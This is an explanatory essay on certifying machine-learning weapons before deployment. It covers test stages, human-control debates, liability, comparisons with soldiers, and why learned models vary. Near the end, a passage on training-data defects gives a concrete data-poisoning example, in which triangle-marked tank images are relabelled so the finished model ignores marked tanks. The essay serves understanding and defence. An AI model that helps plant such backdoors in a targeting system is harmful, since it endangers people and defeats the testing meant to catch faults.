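# Certifying machine-learning weapons before deployment

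## What it means to certify a weapon, and what a learned component is

Certification is a formal statement by an accountable authority that a given version of a system meets a stated standard under stated conditions. Aviation regulators certify airliners, and armed forces do something similar when they test a new missile and approve it for issue to troops. The practice developed for machines whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. In a learning-enabled weapon, a model fitted to data performs some function, such as recognising targets, for which engineers would otherwise have written rules.

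Governments disagree about what to do with weapons that pick their own targets, whether or not they use machine learning. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but United States policy does not prohibit such weapons. Certification is one proposed alternative. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that these weapons should have to pass strict tests before use. Whether passing a test is meaningful for a learned component depends a good deal on how engineers build it.

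### How a target-recognition model is made

Suppose engineers want a camera system to identify tanks. They might write rules by hand that classify an object as a tank if it is warmer than the ground around it, is between six and eight metres long, and has a long thin shape sticking out of the top. Each condition is a line of code, so if the system mistakes a farm trailer for a tank, someone can find the line that caused the error. But the system can't measure the length of a tank half hidden behind a hedge, and engineers can't write rules for every such exception.

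Machine learning replaces the list of instructions with examples. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) write in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the resulting program does its task "without constructing a set of exact solution instructions ahead of time". To build a program that recognises tanks, for example, people collect thousands of images and label each one as a tank, lorry, tractor or empty field. The model is a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the brightness of every pixel into one number per label. In training, a computer runs an image through the model, compares the result with the human label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the model makes few errors on the training images. Engineers then try the model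 on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. If they are satisfied, they stop adjusting the weights, and the model is then called frozen. Some systems keep learning in use, which makes them harder still to certify.

For each object in view, the model produces a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.93 for "tank" means a 93 per cent chance that the object is a tank. The model computes the score and the label through the same arithmetic, so both can be wrong together. Cummings's essay reproduces simulator pictures of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, first in normal poses and then in odd ones. A deep-learning algorithm had to name each vehicle, and it attached a probability to every label, including the wrong ones.

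People set the threshold that a score must reach before the weapon attacks. At a threshold of 0.99, the weapon will pass over most doubtful shapes, including real tanks under camouflage nets. At 0.6, it will hit more tanks but also more tractors. If the scores of tanks and tractors overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, so someone has to decide which is worse. Ellis and colleagues observe that for a self-driving car, stopping unnecessarily is less harmful than failing to stop for a pedestrian. For a weapon, wasting a flight is usually less harmful than hitting the wrong target.

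Often only one component of a system is learned. Ellis and colleagues distinguish end-to-end designs, in which a learned model turns sensor data into steering commands, from modular ones, in which a learned perception component feeds a separate planner. They describe modular designs as more common in autonomous vehicles. Modular designs are also easier to certify, because the parts that keep the vehicle inside a boundary, for example, can remain rules that a person can read.

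### Automated, autonomous and learned

These words have different meanings, and writers use "autonomous" in at least two ways. Cummings distinguishes the systems by their task. An automated system applies clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, while an autonomous one has to make sense of an unstructured world and choose under uncertainty. Many systems fall in between. The Tomahawk cruise missile, which Cummings calls a hybrid, flies more than a thousand miles and hits within metres of a fixed, well-mapped target that people chose days or weeks earlier. It navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored digital map, a reliable form of computer vision that uses no machine learning.

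The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American directive usually known by its number, 3000.09, draws the line elsewhere. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its homing, because the classification depends almost entirely on the operator's role.

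The American definition treats autonomy and learning as separate properties. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets using radar and fixed rules can be autonomous without any learned component. A missile that a pilot has locked on to one tank may use a learned model to hold the lock and still be semi-autonomous. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one definition, depending on the mode they are in. There is no agreed international definition, and the American one may change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The learned part is harder to certify, and the problem is most serious when the weapon is also autonomous, because no person then checks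 the model's output before the attack.

### A sentence with five blanks

Stripped of its paperwork, a certificate for such a weapon is one sentence:

> Version ___ of this weapon, used within ___, will make unintended engagements at a rate no higher than ___. The evidence supports this claim with ___ confidence, and ___ is accountable for it.

The version has to cover everything that could alter behaviour, including the weights, because two models with the same name but different weights are different models. The second blank is the operating envelope, meaning the places, times, weather, targets and enemy behaviour for which the certificate holds.

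The third blank is a limit on unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also counts unacceptable levels of collateral damage as unintended engagements. It accepts that the limit will not be zero. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The mission condition matters because a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements. The limit can be a plain number or a comparison. Cummings wants a comparison in which the weapon does significantly better than people in similar circumstances.

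The confidence in the fourth blank is a statistical measure of the evidence, not the model's confidence score. Ten clean trials and a thousand clean trials might both suggest a low error rate, but the thousand are much stronger evidence of it. The American directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no figure. The last blank names whoever is accountable, and without that name the sentence only reports a laboratory result.

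One invented example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. The operator draws a box on a map, a few kilometres on a side, and sets a time limit. The munition flies to the box, where its camera films the ground and a frozen model scores every object that might be a vehicle. When the score for "armoured vehicle" stays above the threshold for several frames in a row, the munition attacks. If time runs out first, it disarms itself and comes down in an empty spot that the operator had marked. The operator can call it off while the radio link holds, but it needs no further order to attack.

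This munition is autonomous under the American definition because the operator has picked only a place and a kind of target. Under the directive, a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* notes that a loitering munition would fall outside the definition if it waits for a good moment to strike something a person has already chosen.

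With the blanks filled in, its certificate might read:

> The first production version has the same camera, flight software and frozen model as the tested one. It will make no more than one unintended engagement in every hundred attacks when used by day, in dry weather, over open farmland, against tanks and tracked troop carriers whose crews use nets and smoke but no purpose-built decoys. The evidence supports this with ninety-five per cent confidence. The deputy defence minister answers for this statement.

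The figures of one in a hundred and ninety-five per cent are illustrative. Together they mean roughly that if the true rate were worse than one in a hundred, the weapon would have failed the tests at least nineteen times out of twenty.

### The usual order of work

A weapon goes through a series of steps before it is certified, and each step can catch faults that the others tend to miss. In practice the steps overlap, and a weapon that fails one returns to an earlier step.

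Certification starts with setting requirements. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) lists four things any test needs: the tasks the system is for, outcomes that testers can measure, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a choice of test points that lets testers infer performance across the conditions. The study comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the US government. Porter and colleagues think artificial intelligence leaves this list unchanged but affects how well the standard techniques for each item work. Setting requirements exposes vague terms. "Armoured vehicle", for example, leaves it unclear whether to count a wreck, or an army ambulance built on the same tracked hull as a troop carrier.

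Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. For the code that keeps the munition inside its box, engineers can read the program, simulate it and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically, although Ellis and colleagues warn that exhaustive methods scale badly as the number of possible situations grows. The recognition model has hardly any specification to check it against. Nobody can write down in pixels what a tank looks like, which is why the engineers used labelled images. They can measure accuracy on the test set, but relying on that figure means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected, so it can overstate how well the model will perform. Validation, done alongside verification, is checking that the specification fits the real task. If enemy crews have begun welding cages over their turrets, a munition can meet its specification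 and still be unsuited to the task.

In developmental testing, engineers test components and then the assembled weapon, often on an instrumented range where they can vary one condition at a time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage for systems that use machine learning. The tests are meant to find faults while they are still fairly cheap to fix, such as low sun dazzling the camera or scores dropping when the munition's camera points straight down.

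An operational test is a trial of the complete weapon, run by military users under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the American rules. Realism covers more than the target. The department's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists maintainers, network administrators and the help desk among what testers may need to include in the cybersecurity part of a trial. Operational tests reveal faults in how machine, crew and enemy interact. For example, a tired operator may draw the box one grid square too far east, or the soldiers playing the enemy may park under trees. Good laboratory results can't replace these tests, because technical measures of a module may not track operational performance. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes this point about AI-enabled systems in particular.

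The legal weapons review comes next. In this review, a state assesses whether a new weapon would be unlawful, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. Lawyers can find that a reliable weapon cannot lawfully be used in the role its buyers intend. They depend on the testers for the facts. In the United States, a preliminary review takes place before formal development begins.

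The last step is approval to field the weapon, that is, to release it for operational use rather than for tests and exercises. This step seldom uncovers new faults. The approving official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can refuse approval or narrow the conditions in which the weapon may be used, for example by excluding the hour before dusk.

### A fixed certificate for a variable thing

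Certification ends in a fixed statement, and freezing the model fixes its weights, but the model's behaviour in the field still depends on the data it learned from and on what passes in front of the camera. Ellis and colleagues expect such systems to have to act in situations they have never met before. A tester who understands a written rule can reason about untested cases, but Porter and colleagues point out that this isn't possible with a black box, a system whose inner workings the tester cannot follow. Testing every case isn't a workable alternative, and the Pentagon's test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

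Even if a model's error rates never change, the share of its attacks that are unintended can exceed the certified limit when the mix of vehicles changes. Suppose the munition's model triggers an attack on nine in ten of the armoured vehicles it films and on one in a thousand of the other vehicles. Near the front, over many flights, the munitions film a thousand armoured vehicles and a thousand others. That gives 900 intended attacks and one unintended, which is well within the limit of one in a hundred. Some way behind the front, at harvest time, they film a hundred armoured vehicles and ten thousand civilian tractors, cars and lorries. That gives 90 intended attacks and ten unintended, so one attack in ten is unintended. The certificate covers both places because both are open farmland, filmed by day in dry weather.

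## The case for requiring certification before deployment

The main alternative to certification is human control over each attack. In a speech at the US Air Force Academy, Vice President J.D. Vance said that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, quoted him in a letter asking Congress to write that principle into law. Cummings thinks people in combat can seldom exercise such control. In her essay for Technology and Society, she proposed replacing campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification".

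### How much control people have in combat

Her first complaint is that nobody agrees on what meaningful control is. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, but that person may be 4,000 miles from the target. It could also mean that someone watches the weapon until impact and can abort the attack, but then the safeguard is a hurried decision by someone under stress. She gives two cases in which the wrong people died even though humans were in control.

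On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel across the no-fly zone in northern Iraq. American F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an AWACS, the radar aircraft supporting the fighters, had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s from the same aircraft didn't know. One accident investigation counted 130 human errors among the causes.

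In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, the US Air Force dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error.

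Cummings sees uncertainty as the important difference between the cases. The F-15 pilots had to classify moving, unknown aircraft quickly, and she cites research showing that people under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to react. A strike on a building involves much less uncertainty, but the pilot has little to do with the decision. Analysts pick the target, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot mainly has to reach the release point while watching for missiles. Pilots can call off the strike if they notice civilians, but Cummings doubts that someone so busy has meaningful control.

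Two disasters are enough to show that having a person in the cockpit doesn't always prevent a mistake, but not how often human control fails. The embassy case is also a difficult one for advocates of certification. The bomb worked as intended, and certifying its accuracy would not have prevented the mistake, which was in the choice of target.

### The decisions people make earlier

Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control beforehand, when they decide what to attack and under what conditions. She describes two layers of decision. At the strategic layer, a commander certifies that a target is legitimate under the law of armed conflict. At the design layer, people certify that the weapon can find and engage such a target correctly. For the loitering munition, the strategic decision is to attack armoured vehicles in a particular area on a particular afternoon, and the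 design decision is to certify the munition.

The strategic layer has changed since 2019, when Cummings could assume that teams of analysts would spend days or weeks on a fixed target. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in Iran. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, planners now face some of the time pressure that the F-15 pilots faced. That weakens Cummings's claim that the earlier decisions are the meaningful ones, unless someone also certifies the software that helps make them.

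### The standard she proposed

Cummings would require weapons for targets that move or appear unexpectedly to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". They would have to be better at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events, and respecting the rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force. Proving such a margin takes many trials, especially when errors are rare. If a weapon ever met this standard, she argues, armed forces would be obliged to use it, because not using it would lead to more mistaken killings.

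She did not think any learned vision system met the standard in 2019, or would soon. The US military had spent more than 20 years and a great deal of money on automatic target recognition, and newer machine-learning systems still had high false positive rates. She also admitted that nobody knew how to run the test, because engineers couldn't predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify something. Without a known method, the requirement could become an indefinite ban or a formality, depending on who writes the test.

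Cummings wanted international standards, which did not yet exist, and put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them. Both groups would also have to show strong safeguards against hacking.

Cummings (2026) repeats her call for certification in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, and asks the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop specific test protocols and pay for physical test ranges. She is stricter about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a moratorium on using it to control or guide any weapon until people can model and predict its hallucinations. Some of the evidence in her 2026 paper comes from tests of GPT-4 and other old models, and her statement that generative AI can't reliably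 do mathematics is out of date. But her case for a moratorium depends on whether anyone can predict the errors, and errors can become much rarer without becoming predictable.

### Making manufacturers liable

Cummings wrote in 2019 that American weapons manufacturers have indemnity against accidents on the battlefield, and she wanted to abolish it, especially for autonomous weapons. One argument for abolishing it is that a company that has to pay for unintended engagements has a reason to look for faults before it sells the weapon. The company also usually knows more than the buyer about how it trained the model.

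There is also a moral case for certification. Miller (2025), a philosopher, argues that politicians and commanders are responsible for the harm if they field a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) favours a model in which everyone who deals with a system has a duty to take reasonable care over their own part. After an accident, investigators would review the system's whole life to find who breached that duty, much as they do after a plane crash.

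A certificate could divide the blame between manufacturer and commander, which would help address the objection that manufacturers don't decide where a weapon is used. The manufacturer would be responsible for failures inside the operating envelope, and the commander for any use outside it. The division is not always this clear. In the harvest example, the munition exceeded its certified limit without leaving its envelope, so the fault lies with whoever drew the envelope too widely.

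Liability also seems fair only if a manufacturer can refuse some uses, since it would be hard to justify making a company pay for a use it had tried to forbid. Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026).

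### What a state owes before a war

Cummings supports testing as a way to reduce mistakes. Another argument for it comes from just war theory, which has traditionally covered when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer branch, *jus ante bellum*, covers how a state may prepare for war. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) accept that a state may develop such weapons to protect its population, but argue that it must test them rigorously and review their legality before deployment. They argue that it must also develop them in a way that doesn't frighten other states into fielding untested ones.

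Advocates of certification give two reasons why machine-learning weapons need special care. The systems tend to be brittle, meaning they work badly outside the circumstances they were built for, and operators may not notice when that happens. They can also be opaque, so an operator can't tell why the system recommends an attack. In a crisis, a rival may not know whether a machine's action was intended, and may assume that it was.

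This duty covers more than Cummings's standard does. Regan and Davidovic include software that only advises, because it can shape what people believe about a situation even when those people make the final decision. A system like Maven would therefore need testing too. They also want testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including a person doing the same job, and they want the weapon released gradually, much as hospitals give junior doctors more freedom as they gain experience. The munition might at first only point out vehicles to an operator, then attack with the operator's approval, and much later attack alone.

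A state may cut its own tests short because it fears a less careful rival. Outsiders can't see whether a drone runs learned software, so each side may suspect that the other is ahead. Regan and Davidovic advise governments to avoid talk of an arms race and to publish how they test, without the technical details. The United States has recently done rather the opposite. In its 2025 National Security Strategy it vows to dominate autonomous weapons, and in a January 2026 memo Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for "eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) quotes his call for adoption at "wartime speed". Cummings adds that the government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI.

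A state still has a duty to certify its weapons before deployment when a rival is rushing to deploy, but the rival's rush makes that duty harder to fulfil. The state gives up less by testing than it appears to, though, because an untested weapon may attack its own side. Regan and Davidovic point out that states ordinarily want to test their weapons, if only to be sure they can control them.

### Accepting some unpredictability

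Weaker evidence about a weapon may be acceptable if its use is more tightly limited. Miller makes this argument about weapons that keep learning after they enter service. He says that control is a matter of degree and that some loss of it may be acceptable. His example is a weapon that can't update itself during a mission, carries a small explosive charge and travels a few kilometres in good conditions, in a place that civilians left long ago. The stakes also matter, and he mentions Ukraine's defence against Russia as a case where they are arguably high enough.

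Miller would still prohibit any weapon that a person cannot override. A person can no longer override the loitering munition once the enemy jams its radio link, so a certificate that followed Miller would require it to disarm itself at that point. That would be a large concession, because *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) suggests that working without communications is perhaps the main advantage autonomous weapons have over remotely operated ones.

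Miller's conditions are also hard to apply. Someone has to confirm that the civilians have left, and most governments at war will believe that their stakes are high enough.

### Better than which humans?

The phrase "better than humans" does not specify which humans. Sparrow distinguishes three possible standards when discussing whether weapons can recognise surrender. A machine might have to perform as well as actual soldiers, including negligent ones, or as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort. Or it might have to be nearly perfect, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and there is no obvious upper limit on a machine's performance. If actual crews misidentify four vehicles in a hundred and careful crews misidentify one, a munition that misidentifies two is better than humans by the first standard and worse by the second.

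Sparrow thinks people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the first standard, since any improvement on real soldiers saves lives. Those who think we owe each potential victim a certain amount of care should ask for at least the second. Cummings's wording, "in similar circumstances", suggests a comparison with real soldiers under stress.

But armed forces can change the circumstances. If the F-15 pilots had known what the other AWACS controller knew, they would presumably not have fired. A test that withheld this information from the human side would make the machine look good, although getting the two controllers to talk to each other would have been a much simpler remedy. A munition that outperforms a frightened pilot also may not outperform a drone crew. Miller describes one that studies close-up images of a suspect from several angles before its commander gives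 the order to fire.

Recent laboratory comparisons have the same problem. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, compared models with 19 university students. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to assign it to one of 16 categories, with a cash bonus for good scores. The best models matched or outperformed the best of the students. This is evidence against Cummings's 2019 view that even small changes to an image defeat learned vision. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the students were not trained observers, they had little time, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

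In another experiment, the people compared with a machine differed in expertise. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) used data from 73 people who had 30 seconds to judge whether two photographs showed the same face. They were 27 forensic face examiners, 32 university students and 14 people attending a professional meeting on facial identification. The paper compared their judgements with a neural network's and found that combining the two could improve accuracy. So a weapon might beat an unaided person and still do worse than a person advised by the same model.

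Both experiments used civilian images. Armed forces are reluctant to share how their systems perform, so Cummings studied self-driving cars instead. Half of the crashes in her 2023 California data followed possible false detections, in which the car braked for something that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Only about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes are rear-end collisions. These shares show that the cars fail in different ways from people, but not which crash more often. Cummings also argues that nobody can yet claim that AI drives better than humans, because remote operators help the cars. A fair weapons trial would have to remove any help that the weapon wouldn't have in battle.

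Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, proposes comparing people who use an autonomous weapon with people who use an ordinary one, instead of comparing humans with machines. His example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source it can find. It works very reliably, but a careless commander can fire it where the strongest source is civilian. Testers would give the same mission to one unit with the autonomous weapon and another with its existing weapons, then count the unintended engagements. This test is closer to the choice a commander faces, but it is more expensive, and the result holds only for units with similar training.

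### A better average can hide a worse result

Suppose that 10,000 civilian vehicles pass through the areas where the munition might operate: 9,000 cars and lorries, and 1,000 tractors pulling trailers full of families fleeing the fighting. Human crews mistakenly attack 1% of each kind, or 90 cars and lorries and 10 tractors. The munition mistakenly attacks 18 cars and lorries and 50 tractors. It makes fewer mistakes than the crews overall, 68 against 100, but it attacks five times as many of the tractors carrying families.

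This can happen because training data rarely covers everyone equally well. Conn and colleagues raise the problem for systems that target people by face, posture or movement, where the data may not capture different kinds of people accurately. One remedy is to require the weapon to outperform humans on each group separately. Conn and colleagues warn that more finely divided data takes more time and money. It also leaves fewer trials in each group. A cheaper remedy is to forbid the munition's use wherever refugees may be on the roads, but neither remedy helps a group that the testers didn't think of.

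Soldiers also make more errors with some groups than others. They may be quicker to shoot at people who look like the enemy, so a machine that makes more errors with some groups than others could still be an improvement for the people who were worst off before. Testers can find out whether it is only if they record soldiers' results by group as well.

### When correct recognition isn't enough

An attack on a correctly identified tank can still be unlawful. The laws of war forbid attacks on troops who have clearly surrendered. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and Sparrow thinks a machine could plausibly learn to recognise this. But the munition's model scores only "armoured vehicle", which a surrendered tank still is, so an ordinary recognition test would count the attack as a success.

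Testers could fix part of this by including surrendering crews in the trials and counting any attack on them as a failure. False surrender is harder to deal with. If the munition always spares a tank with open hatches, crews will learn to open them whenever they hear it overhead. A human soldier can sometimes guess that a surrender is a trick, but that requires judging the crew's intentions.

The time between launch and impact also matters. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" with one on a "long leash". A torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had a legitimate target when they did so. The munition's operator has never seen the tank it will attack. Sparrow says he is undecided about using such weapons when they can't reliably recognise surrender. A smaller box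 and a shorter time limit would tighten the leash but make the munition less useful.

Proportionality is even less a matter of recognition. It requires that the military advantage of an attack justify the expected harm to civilians. Miller argues that this is a moral judgement that depends on what is at stake in the battle, and that no physical measurement reliably tracks it. A machine can only use a substitute, such as the number of people near the target. Recognising tanks better than a soldier does doesn't help it decide whether destroying one is worth the lives of two passers-by.

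Cummings argues that people should make this judgement at the strategic layer, before launch. The weapon then only has to check that the conditions they set still hold. In Technology and Society she imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last few seconds and diverts to a less harmful place, which a missile under present forms of human control can't do. This approach works as long as the commander's judgement is still sound at impact. A tank that stood alone in a field when the operator drew the box may be next to a crowded farmhouse an hour later.

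A simple rule, such as no attack when anyone is within 50 metres of the vehicle, would deal with many of these cases. But enemy crews would learn to park beside farmhouses to avoid attack. The certificate would also need another error rate, for how often the munition fails to detect a person within that distance.

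## What makes the behaviour of a learned system vary

A certified error rate is useful only if the weapon goes on behaving as it did in the tests. A frozen model can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. It is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so the same image on the same hardware and software can produce exactly the same scores every time. The common objection that machine learning is non-deterministic, and so a weapon can't keep behaving as tested, is therefore too loose. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, rely on determinism in their proposal for certifying vision systems that help aircraft land.

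The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, makes a related distinction. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which is trained beforehand and stays static in use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. Developers can show that each version of a learned system is safe before it enters service. They can't do this for every version of a system that never stops changing, so the FAA treats learning systems as a research topic. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, sums up the regulator's category as "machine-learned, not machine learning". The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, whose project team included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, concluded in *AFE 87* (2020) that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that don't learn in service.

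People who call a frozen model unpredictable may mean that its behaviour is random or that nobody knows what it will do. Its behaviour is random if, for example, the munition flies past the same tank a hundred times and attacks it 97 times. But it might also mistake one make of grain trailer for a troop carrier every time, without anyone knowing because nobody has tested it on that trailer. Repeating a test helps with randomness, because enough repeats show how often each outcome occurs, but repeating tests that don't include the trailer won't reveal the mistake. Determinism doesn't help either, since every munition in the stockpile has the same weights and will make the same mistake.

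### Training runs that differ by chance

Training involves chance even when the finished model doesn't. The computer usually starts from random weights, shuffles the images, and often crops or flips some of them at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices. If engineers change only the seed, they get a model with different weights and sometimes different mistakes. Durand and colleagues list what engineers should record to be able to repeat a training run, including the data, hardware, software versions, starting weights and seeds. These records don't show that the run produced a good model.

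Models trained from different random seeds can get the same test score while relying on different features, because the training images don't settle which features matter. If every tank in those images has a visible barrel and visible tracks, a model can do well by relying on either. Testing doesn't reveal which one it relies on, because the tanks in the test set also have both. But if a crew drapes a net over the barrel, a model that relies on the tracks still finds the tank, while one that relies on the barrel misses it.

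D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. To see how much such models differ on other data, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

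When compared with each other, two copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, but to 51 per cent of a collection that shows objects in unusual settings and positions. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies were wrong about roughly three-quarters of the unusual photographs, and two models can be wrong in different ways. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did better, but its copies still disagreed on a quarter of the unusual photographs.

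Later work has narrowed the finding. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so they had mostly been lucky with the images. On data like the training data, then, retraining barely changes a model's true accuracy. It can still change which images the model gets wrong. Only 36 per cent of the 60,000 models classified one particular image correctly. Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and test data that differ from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues studied the second case.

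Recent experiments have found large effects in that second case. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights and the order of the data left accuracy on familiar data unchanged, but often moved accuracy on new kinds of data by 10 per cent or more, and in the extreme case by over 90 per cent. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech-recognition model six times from identical starting weights, using different random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on audiobook recordings like those in the training data, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of speech, where the version that had done best on the audiobooks made the most errors. Training on more, and more varied, speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

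Ginjala and colleagues also found that a bigger test doesn't remove the differences between versions trained from different seeds. When they almost quadrupled the number of recordings for comparing accents, they could measure each version's results about nine times more precisely, but the versions differed nearly as much as before. The seed also changed how unequal the error rates were between groups of speakers. The seed used to train a munition's software might likewise affect whether it makes more of its mistakes with lorries or with tractors carrying refugees.

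Testers can find gaps in a test by training extra versions of the model, even though the certificate covers only one set of weights. If ten versions pass the same test but then give different answers about tanks under nets, the test didn't check whether a model can recognise tanks under nets. Repeating the test on the certified model wouldn't reveal these differences. Testers can look for images on which the versions give different answers, then collect more images of that kind.

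### Defects in the training data

Retraining with a new seed may not expose a fault that every version learns from the same data. The simplest such fault comes from a gap in the data. If the engineers filmed all their tractors in summer, the model has no examples of tractors covered in snow, and nobody knows what score it will give one. Flaherty describes a similar problem with an autonomous Royal Navy vessel crossing the Solent, off southern England. The vessel stopped suddenly just before a helicopter flew past its bow at 100 knots. The helicopter was at 100 feet, but it carried a ship-tracking transponder, so the vessel's software treated it as a very fast boat. Trials with ordinary boats would not have exposed the fault, whether engineers had written the software by hand or trained it.

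Labelling errors can corrupt the test as well as the training. Suppose labellers tag 50 test images of army ambulances as troop carriers, because the two vehicles share a hull. A model that has learned the same mistake would be scored correct on all 50, while one that recognised the ambulances would be scored wrong. Repeating the test would produce the same misleading score. A second team could catch the error by labelling the test images independently, preferably with a record of what each vehicle really was.

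A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was an excellent clue in the training images, but it would be no help in a clinic that used the model to make the initial diagnosis. Similarly, if the munition's engineers photographed their tanks on a gravel range and their tractors on farms, a model could score almost perfectly by recognising gravel. This differs from underspecification because the shortcut gives the best score on the training data, so retraining with a new seed will probably lead to the same shortcut. Testers would be more likely to expose it by testing the model on tractors on gravel and tanks in fields.

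An enemy can also create a shortcut on purpose. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the finished model makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. Someone with access to the munition's training images might add a small white triangle to 200 pictures of tanks and label them as lorries. The finished model could still recognise ordinary tanks but ignore any tank with a white triangle. Testers who don't know about the triangle are unlikely to include it in their trials, so a thousand successes could make them more confident without revealing the flaw.

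The best protection against poisoning is to know where the data came from. Durand and colleagues want developers to log every change to the images and labels, and to store a digital fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint shows whether someone altered an image after the engineers stored it, but not whether the image was already poisoned. Durand and colleagues recommend the same care with ready-made models that developers download and adapt, and they want a separate team to keep a test set that the developers never see. EASA, the European aviation regulator, also expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data.

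### Randomness while the model is running

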